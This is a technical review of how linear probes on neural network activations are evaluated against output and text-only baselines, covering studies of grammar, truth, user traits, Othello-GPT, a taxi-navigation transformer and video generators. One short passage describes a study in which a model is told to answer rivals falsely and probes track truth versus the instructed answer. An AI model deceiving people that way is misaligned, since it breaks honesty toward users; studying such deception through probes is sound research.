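If the activations improve on a strong output baseline, they contain information about the target that the chosen summary of the output lacks, but this information may still come from another nuisance variable. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe on the smallest model still had an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 with the premises. Much of the signal therefore came from the conclusion itself. Researchers should control for the output in addition to the other nuisance variables, not in place of them.

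A model may still represent the target even if adding its activations to its output doesn't improve the prediction. For example, if a model always gives a city's latitude correctly, its output predicts the latitude perfectly and the activations add nothing, although the model must have computed or recalled the latitude to answer. Controlling for the output can remove the target because the output is a consequence of what the network computes. But a network that computes only something correlated with the target would also show no gain. To tell these cases apart, researchers can look at examples where the output and the target disagree, or at activations from before the output is settled.

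### Grammar and the probability of a sentence

A language model assigns a probability to every sentence, and ungrammatical sentences tend to be less probable. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models encode grammaticality separately from probability. They trained linear probes on about 50,000 ordinary sentences and on copies with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. They tested the probes on standard collections of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. On one of these, CoLA, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.82, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the sentence's average token log-probability.

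They also added the log-probability to the probe's inputs and found no consistent improvement in any of the six models. This tests what the output adds to the activations, which is the reverse of the question here. The result isn't surprising, since ridge regression could predict the log-probability from the activations with an R² of 0.51 to 0.73.

The same results do give a rough answer to the original question. If adding the log-probability leaves the CoLA score near 0.81, the activations add about 0.12 to the AUROC of the log-probability alone.

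That is a substantial gain, but the baseline is weak. A single very improbable word has little effect on the average log-probability of a long sentence, and the average also depends on how rare the words are. The probes were also trained on examples, while the log-probability baseline was not. A fairer baseline would be a classifier trained on the same sentences, using each token's log-probability and each word's frequency.

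Wang and colleagues found better evidence that the probes measured more than probability. They tested the probes on grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". Log-probability separated the plausible sentences from the implausible ones better than the probes did, as one would expect if the probes responded mainly to grammar.

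### When the output is wrong

A model's output and the truth disagree whenever the model makes an error, so errors can be used to test which of the two a probe predicts. The researcher fits the probe on ordinary training examples, then counts how often it predicts the true answer and how often it predicts the model's answer on held-out errors. If there are only two possible answers, fitting the probe only on errors would be a mistake, because the probe could score perfectly by detecting the model's output and reversing it.

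Qwen3-4B made 82 errors in Villuri and colleagues' task. The probe was correct on 63.4 percent of them and matched the model's wrong answer on the rest. If the trials were independent, a result at least this far from 50 percent would occur by chance about 2 percent of the time. This is some evidence that the activations contain information missing from the model's answer, but the probe is far from a reliable way to correct the model.

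Some studies report much higher probe scores on trials the model gets wrong, but they compare the probe only with the model's top answer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the last layer found the correct value on 73.9 percent of the trials where the model chose a wrong one, compared with about 2 percent by chance. The logits are a nearly linear function of the last layer, so a probe on the full set of logits could probably find the correct value too.

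Ravulapalli and Chadha give a simple example of why a correct probe on errors doesn't show that the logits lack the information. Suppose the correct answer $Z$ is 0 or 1, the activations encode it exactly, and the logits for the two answers are

$$S = (0,\; Z - 2).$$

The logit for answer 1 is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the activations gives the correct answer on every input the model gets wrong, but so does a decoder that checks whether that logit is −2 or −1.

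They then tried to make the fair comparison on a real model, Pythia-1.4B. They listed six entities in a prompt, each with a task, added distracting text, and asked for one entity's task. At the end of training, a probe at a layer chosen on separate data recovered the correct task on 95.3 percent of the model's errors. In another experiment, they fitted one decoder to the final activations and another to the candidates' logits. On 193 errors, the activation decoder was 14.0 percent accurate and the logit decoder 18.1 percent, with no clear difference in log-loss. Guessing among the six listed tasks would give about 17 percent, so neither decoder worked well enough for the comparison to be very informative. Each decoder had only 20 training examples per task and was tested on new prompt wording.

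When six models gave wrong answers on programs that change the value of a variable, probes recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as guessing among the listed values would. The probes didn't beat the logits for any of the models.

A probe might also compute the right answer itself. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) found that probes could often recover the correct result of a calculation that the model got wrong, but warns that the probes may have extracted the two numbers and done the arithmetic. Even a linear probe can add two numbers if the activations encode both linearly, because the sum is then also a linear function of the activations. A second probe trained on a different arithmetic rule, similar to the swapped meanings in Jin and Rinard's grid world, would help measure how much the probe contributes.

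### Before the output is settled

A researcher can fit two probes at earlier layers, one for the target and one for the model's eventual output. If the target becomes decodable several layers before the output does, the target probe is probably not relying on the output. If both become decodable together, the comparison doesn't show whether the target probe relies on the output.

Earlier layers may contain information that the last layer does not. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences generated by processes with hidden states. For each sequence, they calculated the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. They used linear regression to predict the belief state from the activations.

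One process emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. An ideal predictor has to remember the first bit to predict the third, but the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was. The belief states after a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 therefore differ, even though they give the same next-token prediction. For this process, the regression failed on the last layer's activations but succeeded on the activations of all the layers together.

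Shai and colleagues then tested two possible explanations for the distances between pairs of decoded belief states. Distances between the true belief states explained them with an R² of 0.95, while distances between the true next-token probabilities gave an R² of 0.31. For another process, Mess3, both explanations fitted well, so the experiment couldn't distinguish between them. This comparison is close to an output baseline for a world model, but it uses the ideal output instead of the network's own and doesn't measure incremental R².

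A brief literature search found no study that uses a world model's predicted frames or states as the baseline for a probe. Suppose, for example, that a video model is given a clip of a ball rolling towards a block, and the probe's target is the block's mass. Before the collision, the predicted next frame looks the same whatever the mass is, so if the activations predicted the mass better than that frame did, they would contain information not yet visible in the output. Just after the collision, the predicted motion depends on the mass, so this advantage could disappear even if the model encodes the mass just as well as before.

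*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) tests whether a linear probe can predict a physical quantity from each model's activations, and whether the model's forecasts depend on that quantity. In some cases only the first was true, and in others only the second.

### Predicting whether the model will succeed

Many researchers train probes to predict whether a model's answer will be correct. On the question set in *Geometry of Confabulation*, probes on Qwen3-1.7B beat the strongest baseline by only 2.4 percentage points on all questions and 3.0 on questions about events before the model's training cutoff. On obscure questions, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the baseline. On two other question sets, a probe on Llama 3.2 3B gained 21 to 25 points.

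All of these baselines use the prompt, not the model's output. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens was about −0.10 for correct answers and −0.15 for wrong ones, with a lot of overlap, so confidence alone would be a weak baseline. But without a joint comparison, the Llama result can't show that the activations contain information about correctness that the output lacks.

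Researchers who want to predict success before the model answers also have to check that it hasn't already answered. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* studies a model that runs its layers several times for each token. An early test in the paper used the text before the final-answer line, but an audit of 1,557 answers found that 56 percent had already stated the correct conclusion by then.

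The gain of 0.243 AUROC mentioned earlier comes from a stricter test, which used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and answers that hadn't yet stated a conclusion. The baseline was the model's confidence in its tokens, whose AUROC of 0.515 was barely better than chance. On the second set of questions, when the baseline also included the question's difficulty and other features, the gain was 0.053, with a confidence interval of −0.006 to 0.109.

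The probe scored the correct answer higher than a wrong answer to the same question in 74 percent of 73 pairs. A separate language model fine-tuned on the same 48 tokens of text reached 72 percent, so the text already contained about as much information as the probe picked up. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76 percent of the time when the wrong answer was going to come sooner than the correct one, and 52 percent otherwise. It may have been detecting that the model was about to answer too soon.

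For agents, task difficulty can account for nearly all of a probe's success. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but it can't predict which attempts at either task will fail. In the paper's larger data sets, more than 99.9 percent of the comparisons used to compute an ordinary AUROC are between attempts at different tasks or by different models.

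They probed two open models after one to ten turns of each attempt, using ten attempts per model at each of 500 programming tasks. Within tasks, the probes' AUROC averaged 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other, where chance is 0.5. For the model with the less precise estimate, they could rule out an AUROC above about 0.55, but not a smaller signal. In the ordinary comparison, three measures of how long the attempt had run beat the probe by 0.03 to 0.09, but they were no better than chance within tasks.

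Predictions from the agents' visible behaviour were also close to chance at these early stages, but improved later. In another data set, the within-task AUROC of behaviour-based predictors rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. In simulations with fixed computing budgets, stopping attempts early helped only when AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93.

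## Language models: places, dates, truth and user traits re-scored

Several well-known studies have used probes to argue that language models represent where places are, when events happened, whether statements are true and what traits their users have. In October 2026, Garg re-scored these probes against floors that use only the text the models received. Some claims hold up well, but others rest on scores that word counts can match.

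### How the text floors work

To compute a floor, Garg counts the short character sequences in each name, statement or conversation, as well as the words and word pairs in statements and conversations. Garg then trains simple classifiers or regressions on the original researchers' data to predict the target from these counts. This doesn't require running the language model, so anyone can do it for a study with public data.

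These floors are estimates, unlike the exact ones in Garg's meta-analysis experiment. The character counts of a place name nearly always identify the place, so in principle they contain everything the model received. A simple classifier still predicts the target imperfectly from these counts because it learns only from the labelled examples, whereas the language model can also use information from its training. A better classifier or more examples could raise the floor. Garg's estimated floors may therefore be too low, which would make the headroom scores too high.

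Garg can't estimate the best possible score for predicting a city's latitude from its name and so sets the ceiling at 1. If the true ceiling is lower, the headroom scores are too low. For places around the world, the floor is 0.61 and the probe on the largest Llama-2 model scores 0.91, for a headroom score of 0.77. A ceiling of 0.95 would raise the headroom score to 0.88. With the ceiling at 1, a floor of 0.75 would lower it to 0.64.

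### Places

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark claimed that Llama-2 models learn linear representations of space and time. They supported this with three sets of places and three sets of dated items. The table gives R² for their linear probes on the smallest and largest models, next to Garg's floors:

| Data | Floor | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Headroom score, 7B | Headroom score, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
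| Places in the world | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

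Spelling predicts location partly because place names look different in different languages. About a quarter of the names in the world dataset also included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Gurnee and Tegmark put the state first so that they wouldn't be probing the activations for the word "Iowa", but the word was still in the model's input.

For the world and the US, the probes score far above the spelling floor, so the activations almost certainly contain geographic information that can't be inferred from the names alone. But Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raised the concern that a probe could simply place every city at the centre of its country. Such a probe could still easily beat the spelling floor, even if the activations encoded nothing about a city's location except its country. Testing this would require a floor based on country labels, which Garg's analysis doesn't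 include.

Gurnee and Tegmark addressed this themselves by holding out one country at a time. They measured each prediction by its proximity error, which is the share of all places whose predicted locations are closer to a place's true location than that place's own prediction is. A perfect probe scores 0 and random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when they held out the country. Holding out US states raised it from 0.121 to 0.188.

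If the model had only a separate feature for each country, the probe could not learn coordinates for a country missing from its training data, and it should do roughly as badly as guessing. The errors are much lower than that, which is evidence against this explanation. However, the probes tended to place held-out countries in the right direction but not at the right location. Gurnee and Tegmark call the result weak evidence for a map, because the model could have features for groups of places that cross national borders. For example, a feature for the Balkans would place a held-out Balkan country near its neighbours. Spelling could help in the same way, since neighbouring countries often have similar place names. Garg computed floors only for the original split, so it is unclear how well spelling alone would locate a held-out country.

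The New York City result is much weaker. The floor's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.29 to 0.37, so the largest model's score of 0.36 falls inside it and the smallest model's 0.22 falls below it. Many of the names contain a borough or a number that gives a clue to the location, and Garg points out that larger models might just make better use of these clues. Gurnee and Tegmark had taken the largest model's better score as a sign that large enough models could form detailed maps of cities. When they held out whole boroughs, the largest model's proximity error was 0.433, not far from what guessing would give.

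This doesn't show that Llama-2 has no map of New York. The probe and the spelling model have similar scores, but they may be accurate for different places. Garg compared them as separate predictors, and a predictor that used both names and activations could score well above either.

### Dates

Names also predict dates fairly well. The floor for historical figures is 0.60, probably because naming customs changed a lot over the 3,000 years the data cover. Headlines often mention something that dates them. One in the data describes pilgrims as "socially distanced", so it almost certainly comes from 2020.

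The strongest result is for songs, films and books, where the floor is only 0.16. The original split kept all works by the same creator on one side, which may be why spelling helped so little. The floor is uncertain, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.28, but the largest model's headroom score stays between 0.85 and 0.88 across that range. However, the prompts named the creator, as in "Stephen King's It", so a model that represented only when each creator was active could probably score well too.

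Gurnee and Tegmark also held out whole centuries, decades or years. For the largest model, proximity error rose only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, from 0.105 to 0.122 for entertainment and from 0.182 to 0.200 for headlines. This is an easier test than holding out a country, because a missing decade usually lies between two decades the probe trained on.

### Truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023) argued in *The Geometry of Truth* that large enough language models linearly represent the truth of factual statements. They wrote sets of simple statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger, and added negated versions of the city and translation statements. Then they tested whether a probe trained on one set worked on another.

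Within most sets, wording predicts truth little better than chance, partly because the sets were carefully designed. For example, Marks and Tegmark chose the countries in false city statements with the same frequencies as in true ones, so a statement ending in "China" isn't more likely to be true. The exceptions are the number comparisons, where the wording floor is 0.99 for "larger than" and 0.97 for "smaller than".

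A word-count classifier can do this well because it can learn to compare the numbers. The statements cover every pair of 45 number words between fifty-one and ninety-nine. Suppose the classifier adds $n$ for each number $n$ in the statement, and subtracts $2n$ if the number follows "than". For "$x$ is larger than $y$", the total is

$$x + y - 2y = x - y,$$

which is positive exactly when the statement is true. A classifier can learn such weights from the labelled examples. A probe could learn them too, so a high score within these sets says very little about whether the model represents truth.

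Transfer between sets is more informative, because knowing which number words are large doesn't help with Spanish. These are accuracies for probes based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements:

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
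| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the activations encode something common to true statements on very different topics. The probability of the text can't easily explain this. A statement's log-probability under the 70B model correlates with its truth at 0.95 for translations but at −0.89 for negated translations, because the model most often predicts the right translation after "does not mean". Marks and Tegmark also trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on sets where probability and truth conflict.

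The last two rows show failures. Every "smaller than" statement has the opposite label from the "larger than" statement about the same numbers, so a classifier that learned only from "larger than" gets every one wrong. The 13B probe got almost all of them wrong, which suggests that it mostly detected whether the first number was larger.

A decomposition that Bürger and colleagues proposed in 2024 helps explain why negation causes trouble. Suppose that going from a false to a true statement moves the activations by $g + p$ in plain statements and by $g - p$ in negated ones. Here $g$ is a general truth direction and $p$ is a direction whose sign depends on whether the statement is negated. A difference-of-means probe trained only on plain statements uses the direction $g + p$. On negated statements, the truth then changes its score by

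$$(g + p)\cdot(g - p) = |g|^2 - |p|^2,$$

which is negative if $p$ is longer than $g$. The probe then ranks false statements above true ones. If the training data contain equal numbers of both kinds, the $p$ terms cancel and the probe uses $g$.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) measured the two directions at different depths. At layer 7, $p$ explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and $g$ about 0.1. By the middle layers, $g$ explained more than $p$. A truth probe trained on a single early layer may therefore mostly reflect how the statement is phrased.

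It is also unclear whether the shared direction represents truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, which they acknowledge can't separate truth from common belief. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trains its probes in much the same way, and warns that they may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. It found that a direction for claims that people of a past era believed was nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is only weak evidence that the two properties are distinct, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular.

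A truth probe may instead track the model's own answer. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) used a game in which the model was told to answer allies truthfully and rivals falsely. Probes fitted on answers to allies, where the true answer and the instructed answer coincide, tracked the truth at middle layers but reversed at later ones.

### User traits

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, reported that Llama-2-Chat-13B has an internal model of its user. They trained probes to predict a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Real conversations labeled with these traits were hard to find, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write conversations with imaginary users. The prompt stated the user's trait and asked for a conversation that reflected it.

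Chen and colleagues fitted their "reading" probes after adding the start of a chatbot message, such as "I think the gender of this user is". They fitted their "control" probes, which they later used to steer the model, at the end of the user's last message. Garg's word-count classifier does about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes:

| Trait | Wording floor (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
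|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 (0.97 to 0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.92 (0.89 to 0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.97 (0.96 to 0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.96 (0.95 to 0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

The floor is about as high when the classifier receives only the user's messages, so the cues aren't just in how the chatbot replied.

Chen and colleagues argued that the probes weren't simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose with depth. But the reading probes use the activations for the last word of the added message, which is the same in every conversation, so before the first layer these activations contain nothing about the user. Accuracy has to rise as later layers bring in information from the conversation, even if that information is only a few telling words.

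Garg also trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, and the floor fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. Garg takes this to mean that some of the cues come from the writing style of the model that generated the conversation. For gender, though, a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached only 0.77, against 0.76 after transfer, so those conversations seem to contain weaker cues to gender.

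A test with 19 real users isn't evidence that the dashboard's user model is accurate either. The dashboard's average accuracy for age, gender and education was 78 percent after six turns. All 19 users had at least a college degree, at least 17 were aged 18 to 34, and 11 were women, so always guessing a college-educated woman between 18 and 64 would have averaged at least 82 percent. That guess uses information about the participants that the probes didn't have, but it shows that a score of 78 percent doesn't require telling one user from another.

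*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) trained similar probes on two larger collections of human conversations. At some later layers, the probes beat both random guessing and always guessing the most common answer. This is a better test, but neither baseline uses the text, and the topics people choose may well predict their age or gender.

Garg concludes that the original scores neither establish nor rule out a user model, and that testing for one requires conversations whose wording doesn't cue the trait. Taken literally, this would make the test impossible, because the model receives only the text and would have nothing to infer the trait from. A more practical test would use cues that require background knowledge to interpret and can't be learned from the training examples. For example, researchers could train the probe and the word-count classifier on conversations about clothes,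 then test both on conversations about travel.

### Which claims survive

The claims that remain supported are about targets that a simple classifier can't learn from the probe's training text. Predicting latitude from an unfamiliar place name requires facts about that place, and a classifier can't learn Spanish from number comparisons. In the weaker cases, the classifier can learn from the training examples which words go with which label, and the same words appear in the test set.

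When the floor is very high, a probing study has little power to support or refute its claim. For user traits, the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so the headroom scores, which range from −1.17 to 0.27, don't mean much. A new test set would help much more than a better probe.

### Benchmark contamination

A split that removes the text cues can also remove most of the apparent signal. *Excess Separability* used probes to look for benchmark contamination, where a model's training data include the questions later used to test it. WikiMIA, a common test set for such methods, contains Wikipedia text from before and after a model's training cutoff. A classifier separated the two groups with 0.86 accuracy without querying the model, so a probe that succeeds on WikiMIA may be detecting topics and dates.

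The study then tested a model whose developers had deliberately added a random half of a benchmark's test questions to its training data. The text classifier's accuracy was about 0.51, so wording was no longer a confound. But a probe's accuracy can change from layer to layer even without memorisation. The study estimated this variation from questions the model hadn't seen and subtracted it.

This correction was so noisy that the one significant result, out of four tests, was no longer significant. That result also looked suspicious because it came from a model that had seen each question 7 times, while a model that had seen them 50 times gave no significant result. The effect also had the opposite sign when the probe read only the first part of each item.

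The study therefore did not confirm contamination in any model, even those known to have trained on the questions. This is better evidence that the method lacks sensitivity than that the models retained no trace of the questions.

### Capability requirements

*Structured but Silent* gives a more favourable example. Its probes predict whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or reasoning, and whether it asks for a change in the world, such as a booking. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three right for 94.0 percent of 920 ordinary test requests, compared with 86.0 percent for the best text classifier.

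The deliberately misleading requests mentioned earlier are a harder test. One says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, then asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests looking up live inventory, but the answer is already in the request. The probes led 79 to 62 percent on the disguised feature, and they got all three features right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 38.6 percent for the best text classifier.

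The probes' lead on all three features grew from 8 to 22 percentage points, but this is partly because misleading wording made the text classifiers so inaccurate. The word-count classifier was right only 44 percent of the time about whether a request needs calculation or reasoning, which is worse than guessing. The probes' lead fell from 57 to 36 percent when measured as a share of the gap between the best text classifier's score and a perfect score. The probes seem to use information that the text classifiers miss, but they still depend considerably on wording.

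The study also compares the probes with the model's own answers, which were right on all three features for only 68 percent of the ordinary requests. It calls the information "structured but silent" because the probes recover it more reliably than the model states it. However, the probes learned the categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model had definitions and four examples in its prompt. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probes having more examples to learn from.

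## World-model networks: board games, navigation and video

In a board game or physics simulator, unlike in the language-model studies, researchers know the rules and can compute the true state at every step. They can therefore build a baseline that leaves out one part of the computation, then test whether the activations supply that part.

### Othello and the colour of a disc

In Othello, two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A move can flip discs several squares away, so the list of moves shows who played on each square but doesn't directly show what colour the disc there is now.

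Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves. The training data were 20 million games of random legal moves and didn't include the board, the colours of the pieces or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when they removed all games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data.

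They then fitted a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. These are the error rates at the best layer:

| Probe | Random weights | Trained on expert games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained networks than on a randomly initialized one, while the nonlinear probe was almost perfect on the network trained on random games. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

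In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a linear representation of the board by labelling each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or the opponent ("theirs"), instead of by its colour. These labels suit the network because it predicts moves for both players, who follow the same rules.

A little algebra shows why the choice of labels matters so much. Let $m$ be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs", and let $p$ be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The colour of a disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then $c = pm$. If both players move equally often and own equally many discs on average, then

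$$E[cm] = E[p\,m^2] = E[p] = 0, \qquad E[cp] = E[p^2 m] = E[m] = 0.$$

Colour is therefore uncorrelated with both $m$ and $p$. Even if the activations contain $m$ and $p$ exactly, a linear probe that uses only these two variables can't predict colour at all, but a nonlinear probe can by multiplying them.

The linear colour probe can still score well above chance by recognising empty squares. About 46 percent of the squares are empty in the positions that Garg tested, so a probe that identified them perfectly and guessed every colour would have an accuracy of

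$$0.46 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.54) = 0.73.$$

Garg's linear colour probe reached 0.74. The 2022 probe on the random network was also right 73 percent of the time.

### Floors that never flip a disc

Garg built three nested floors from summaries of the moves, none of which works out a flip. The ceiling is exactly 1. The table gives the accuracy of each floor for colour, and the share of the headroom that three probes recovered:

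| Information in the floor | Floor | Colour, linear (0.74) | Colour, nonlinear (0.89) | Mine/theirs, linear (0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and position of the square | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Also recent moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Also disc placement | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.92 |

The position floor tests whether a probe shows more than how a typical game fills the board, such as most squares holding a disc late in the game. The recent-moves floor also uses whether either player played on the square in the last four moves, which player did, and how far the square is from the latest move. Beating this floor requires more than a short memory of the game.

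Disc placement adds who played each square and how long ago. This describes the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour, and a baseline built from it gets 64 percent of the occupied squares right. A probe that does better must use some information about the flips.

The linear colour probe scores below the placement floor. Garg also trained linear probes on the activations and placement features combined. Compared with placement features alone, accuracy for colour went from 0.768 to 0.767, while accuracy for mine/theirs rose from 0.808 to 0.989. The activations therefore provide nearly all the information about mine/theirs that the placement features lack.

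The original claim also holds, but only if the probe is nonlinear. Li and colleagues' error rate of 1.7 percent, or an accuracy of 0.983, closes about 91 percent of the gap between the placement baseline and perfect accuracy. Garg's nonlinear colour probe closed only 45 percent, but it had fewer training positions. Li and colleagues also split their data at random by position, so neighbouring positions from one game could be in both the training and validation sets. Garg kept whole games together, which may explain some of the difference.

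Garg notes that the floor would be higher if it included rough rules for guessing flips. If such rules reached 0.95 accuracy, the mine/theirs probe would recover about 72 percent of the headroom instead of 92 percent. That would still be strong evidence, but for a narrower claim.

### A taxi network with a good map and illegal turns

With Othello-GPT, good behaviour and good probe scores go together. A network trained on taxi routes is a harder case, because its behaviour suggested that it had no coherent map. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next turn of a route through Manhattan from the origin, the destination and the turns so far. Their most accurate network predicted a legal turn 99 percent of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its routes was incoherent, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the true map.

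Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked for the map in the activations of the same network. For each of about 4,500 intersections, they averaged the activations from rides that passed through it. They matched activations from held-out rides to the closest average, and 99.7 percent of the matches at the best layer were correct. A linear classifier reached 98.1 percent accuracy.

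The averages also contain the layout of the city. Ridge regression predicted the latitude and longitude of held-out intersections with an R² of 0.988, compared with 0.53 and 0.47 for a network with random weights. Those scores are high for an untrained network. Training rides typically start only nine moves from their destination, so rides through neighbouring intersections have similar origins and destinations. A random network probably preserves enough of this similarity for the averages to reflect location.

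A model could represent where intersections are without representing which streets connect them. To test for streets, Beckmann and colleagues trained one linear probe for each of the eight possible moves. Each probe takes the activations at an intersection and predicts the average activations at the intersection where that move would lead. They held out a quarter of the starting intersections and counted a prediction as correct only if it was closer to the right intersection's average activations than to those of any other of the 4,516 intersections. Accuracy was 89.2 percent, compared with 0.03 percent when they shuffled the targets.

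Shuffling the targets can't rule out a simpler explanation for a probe's accuracy. Much of Manhattan is a regular grid, so a probe might learn that "north" means shifting the location by about one block, then predict the right intersection without any information about streets. A good baseline would apply the same shift to the true coordinates.

A second test avoids the problem because it doesn't train a probe on the answer. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the code for an intersection into the activations, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6 percent of the streets and in the top five for 93.3 percent.

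A network of the same size trained on slightly noisy shortest paths instead of random walks scored only 12.2 percent on the street probe. The probe's success therefore depends heavily on what the network learned, not just on the regular grid.

### Removing the codes for past positions

The network could find its position by adding up all the turns since the origin, or by updating a position that it computed earlier. To distinguish these, Beckmann and colleagues edited the activations from past turns. They found the directions that vary most between intersections, and replaced the part of each past activation along those directions with its average for that turn. They left the origin, the destination and the latest turn intact, recomputed the network's last step, and decoded the current intersection. The results are for rides of 27 to 34 moves:

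| Edit to the past activations | Current intersection decoded |
|---|---|
| None | 99.8% |
| Keep the last twenty positions | 99.2% |
| Keep the last six positions | 91.7% |
| Keep only the last position | 60.0% |
| Remove all past positions | 14.8% |
| Same edit in a random subspace of equal dimension | 99.8% |

Removing any large set of directions could damage a network, and the random subspace controls for that. Removing it left accuracy unchanged, so the number of directions alone can't explain the drop. A random subspace may hold less of the activations' variance than the position directions do, so a stricter control would remove equal variance. However, removing the average direction for each past turn also had little effect, leaving accuracy at 99.0 percent. The network evidently carries its position forward and relies on several past estimates of it.

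Accuracy after the full removal also depended on the length of the ride, falling from 69.2 percent after two to four moves to 14.2 percent after 43 to 60. This makes sense if the network can still add up a few turns from the origin but not dozens.

### Why a good map still led to illegal turns

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed their tangled map from long rides, in which the destination was typically 32 moves from the origin, compared with nine in training. On these rides, Beckmann and colleagues could still decode the current intersection 99 percent of the time, but 8.5 percent of the rides included an illegal turn.

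These two numbers are compatible. If each step independently had a one percent chance of error, about 40 percent of 50-step rides would contain at least one error. Most such errors are harmless because the network gives similar codes to intersections with the same legal turns, so when it mistakes one for another, its next turn is usually still legal.

The harmful errors happen mainly late in a ride when the destination is still far away. These situations made up 5.4 percent of the test states and 57.4 percent of the failures, but only 0.1 percent of the states in ordinary rides. The code for the current position is weaker in these states, and overlapping codes for other intersections interfere with it. Adding the correct code after every move raised the share of rides without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 percent.

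A higher probe score also doesn't guarantee better navigation. A narrower network trained on random walks scored 81.9 percent on the street probe, against 89.2 percent for the larger one. But when the researchers repeatedly forced both networks to take unlikely detours, the narrower one reached its destination on 77.5 percent of rides and the larger one on 63.1 percent.

### Gravity in video generators

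Video generators have no list of moves, and much of the physical state is visible in their input. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues, 2026) studied the open models Wan 2.1, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0. These diffusion models turn noise into a video over many steps, working on a compressed version of it. The researchers rendered 200 simulated videos for each of three scenarios: a rolling ball, colliding balls and a ball flying through the air. They compressed each video, added a known amount of noise, ran one step of the model and recorded its activations.

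Ridge probes then predicted physical quantities from the average activations around the object, an area covering 1 to 2 percent of the frame. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of probe to the model's input, which is the noisy compressed video and a clean first frame. They averaged the input over the same area and kept each video on one side of the split. The table gives R² when noise and signal are equally strong, with the lead over the input baseline in brackets:

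| Quantity | Wan 2.1 | CogVideoX-1.5 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.98 (+0.14) | 0.98 (+0.13) | 0.91 (+0.13) |
| Gravity | 0.92 (+0.65) | 0.90 (+0.69) | 0.61 (+0.31) |
| Launch angle | 0.95 (+0.69) | 0.92 (+0.58) | 0.83 (+0.65) |
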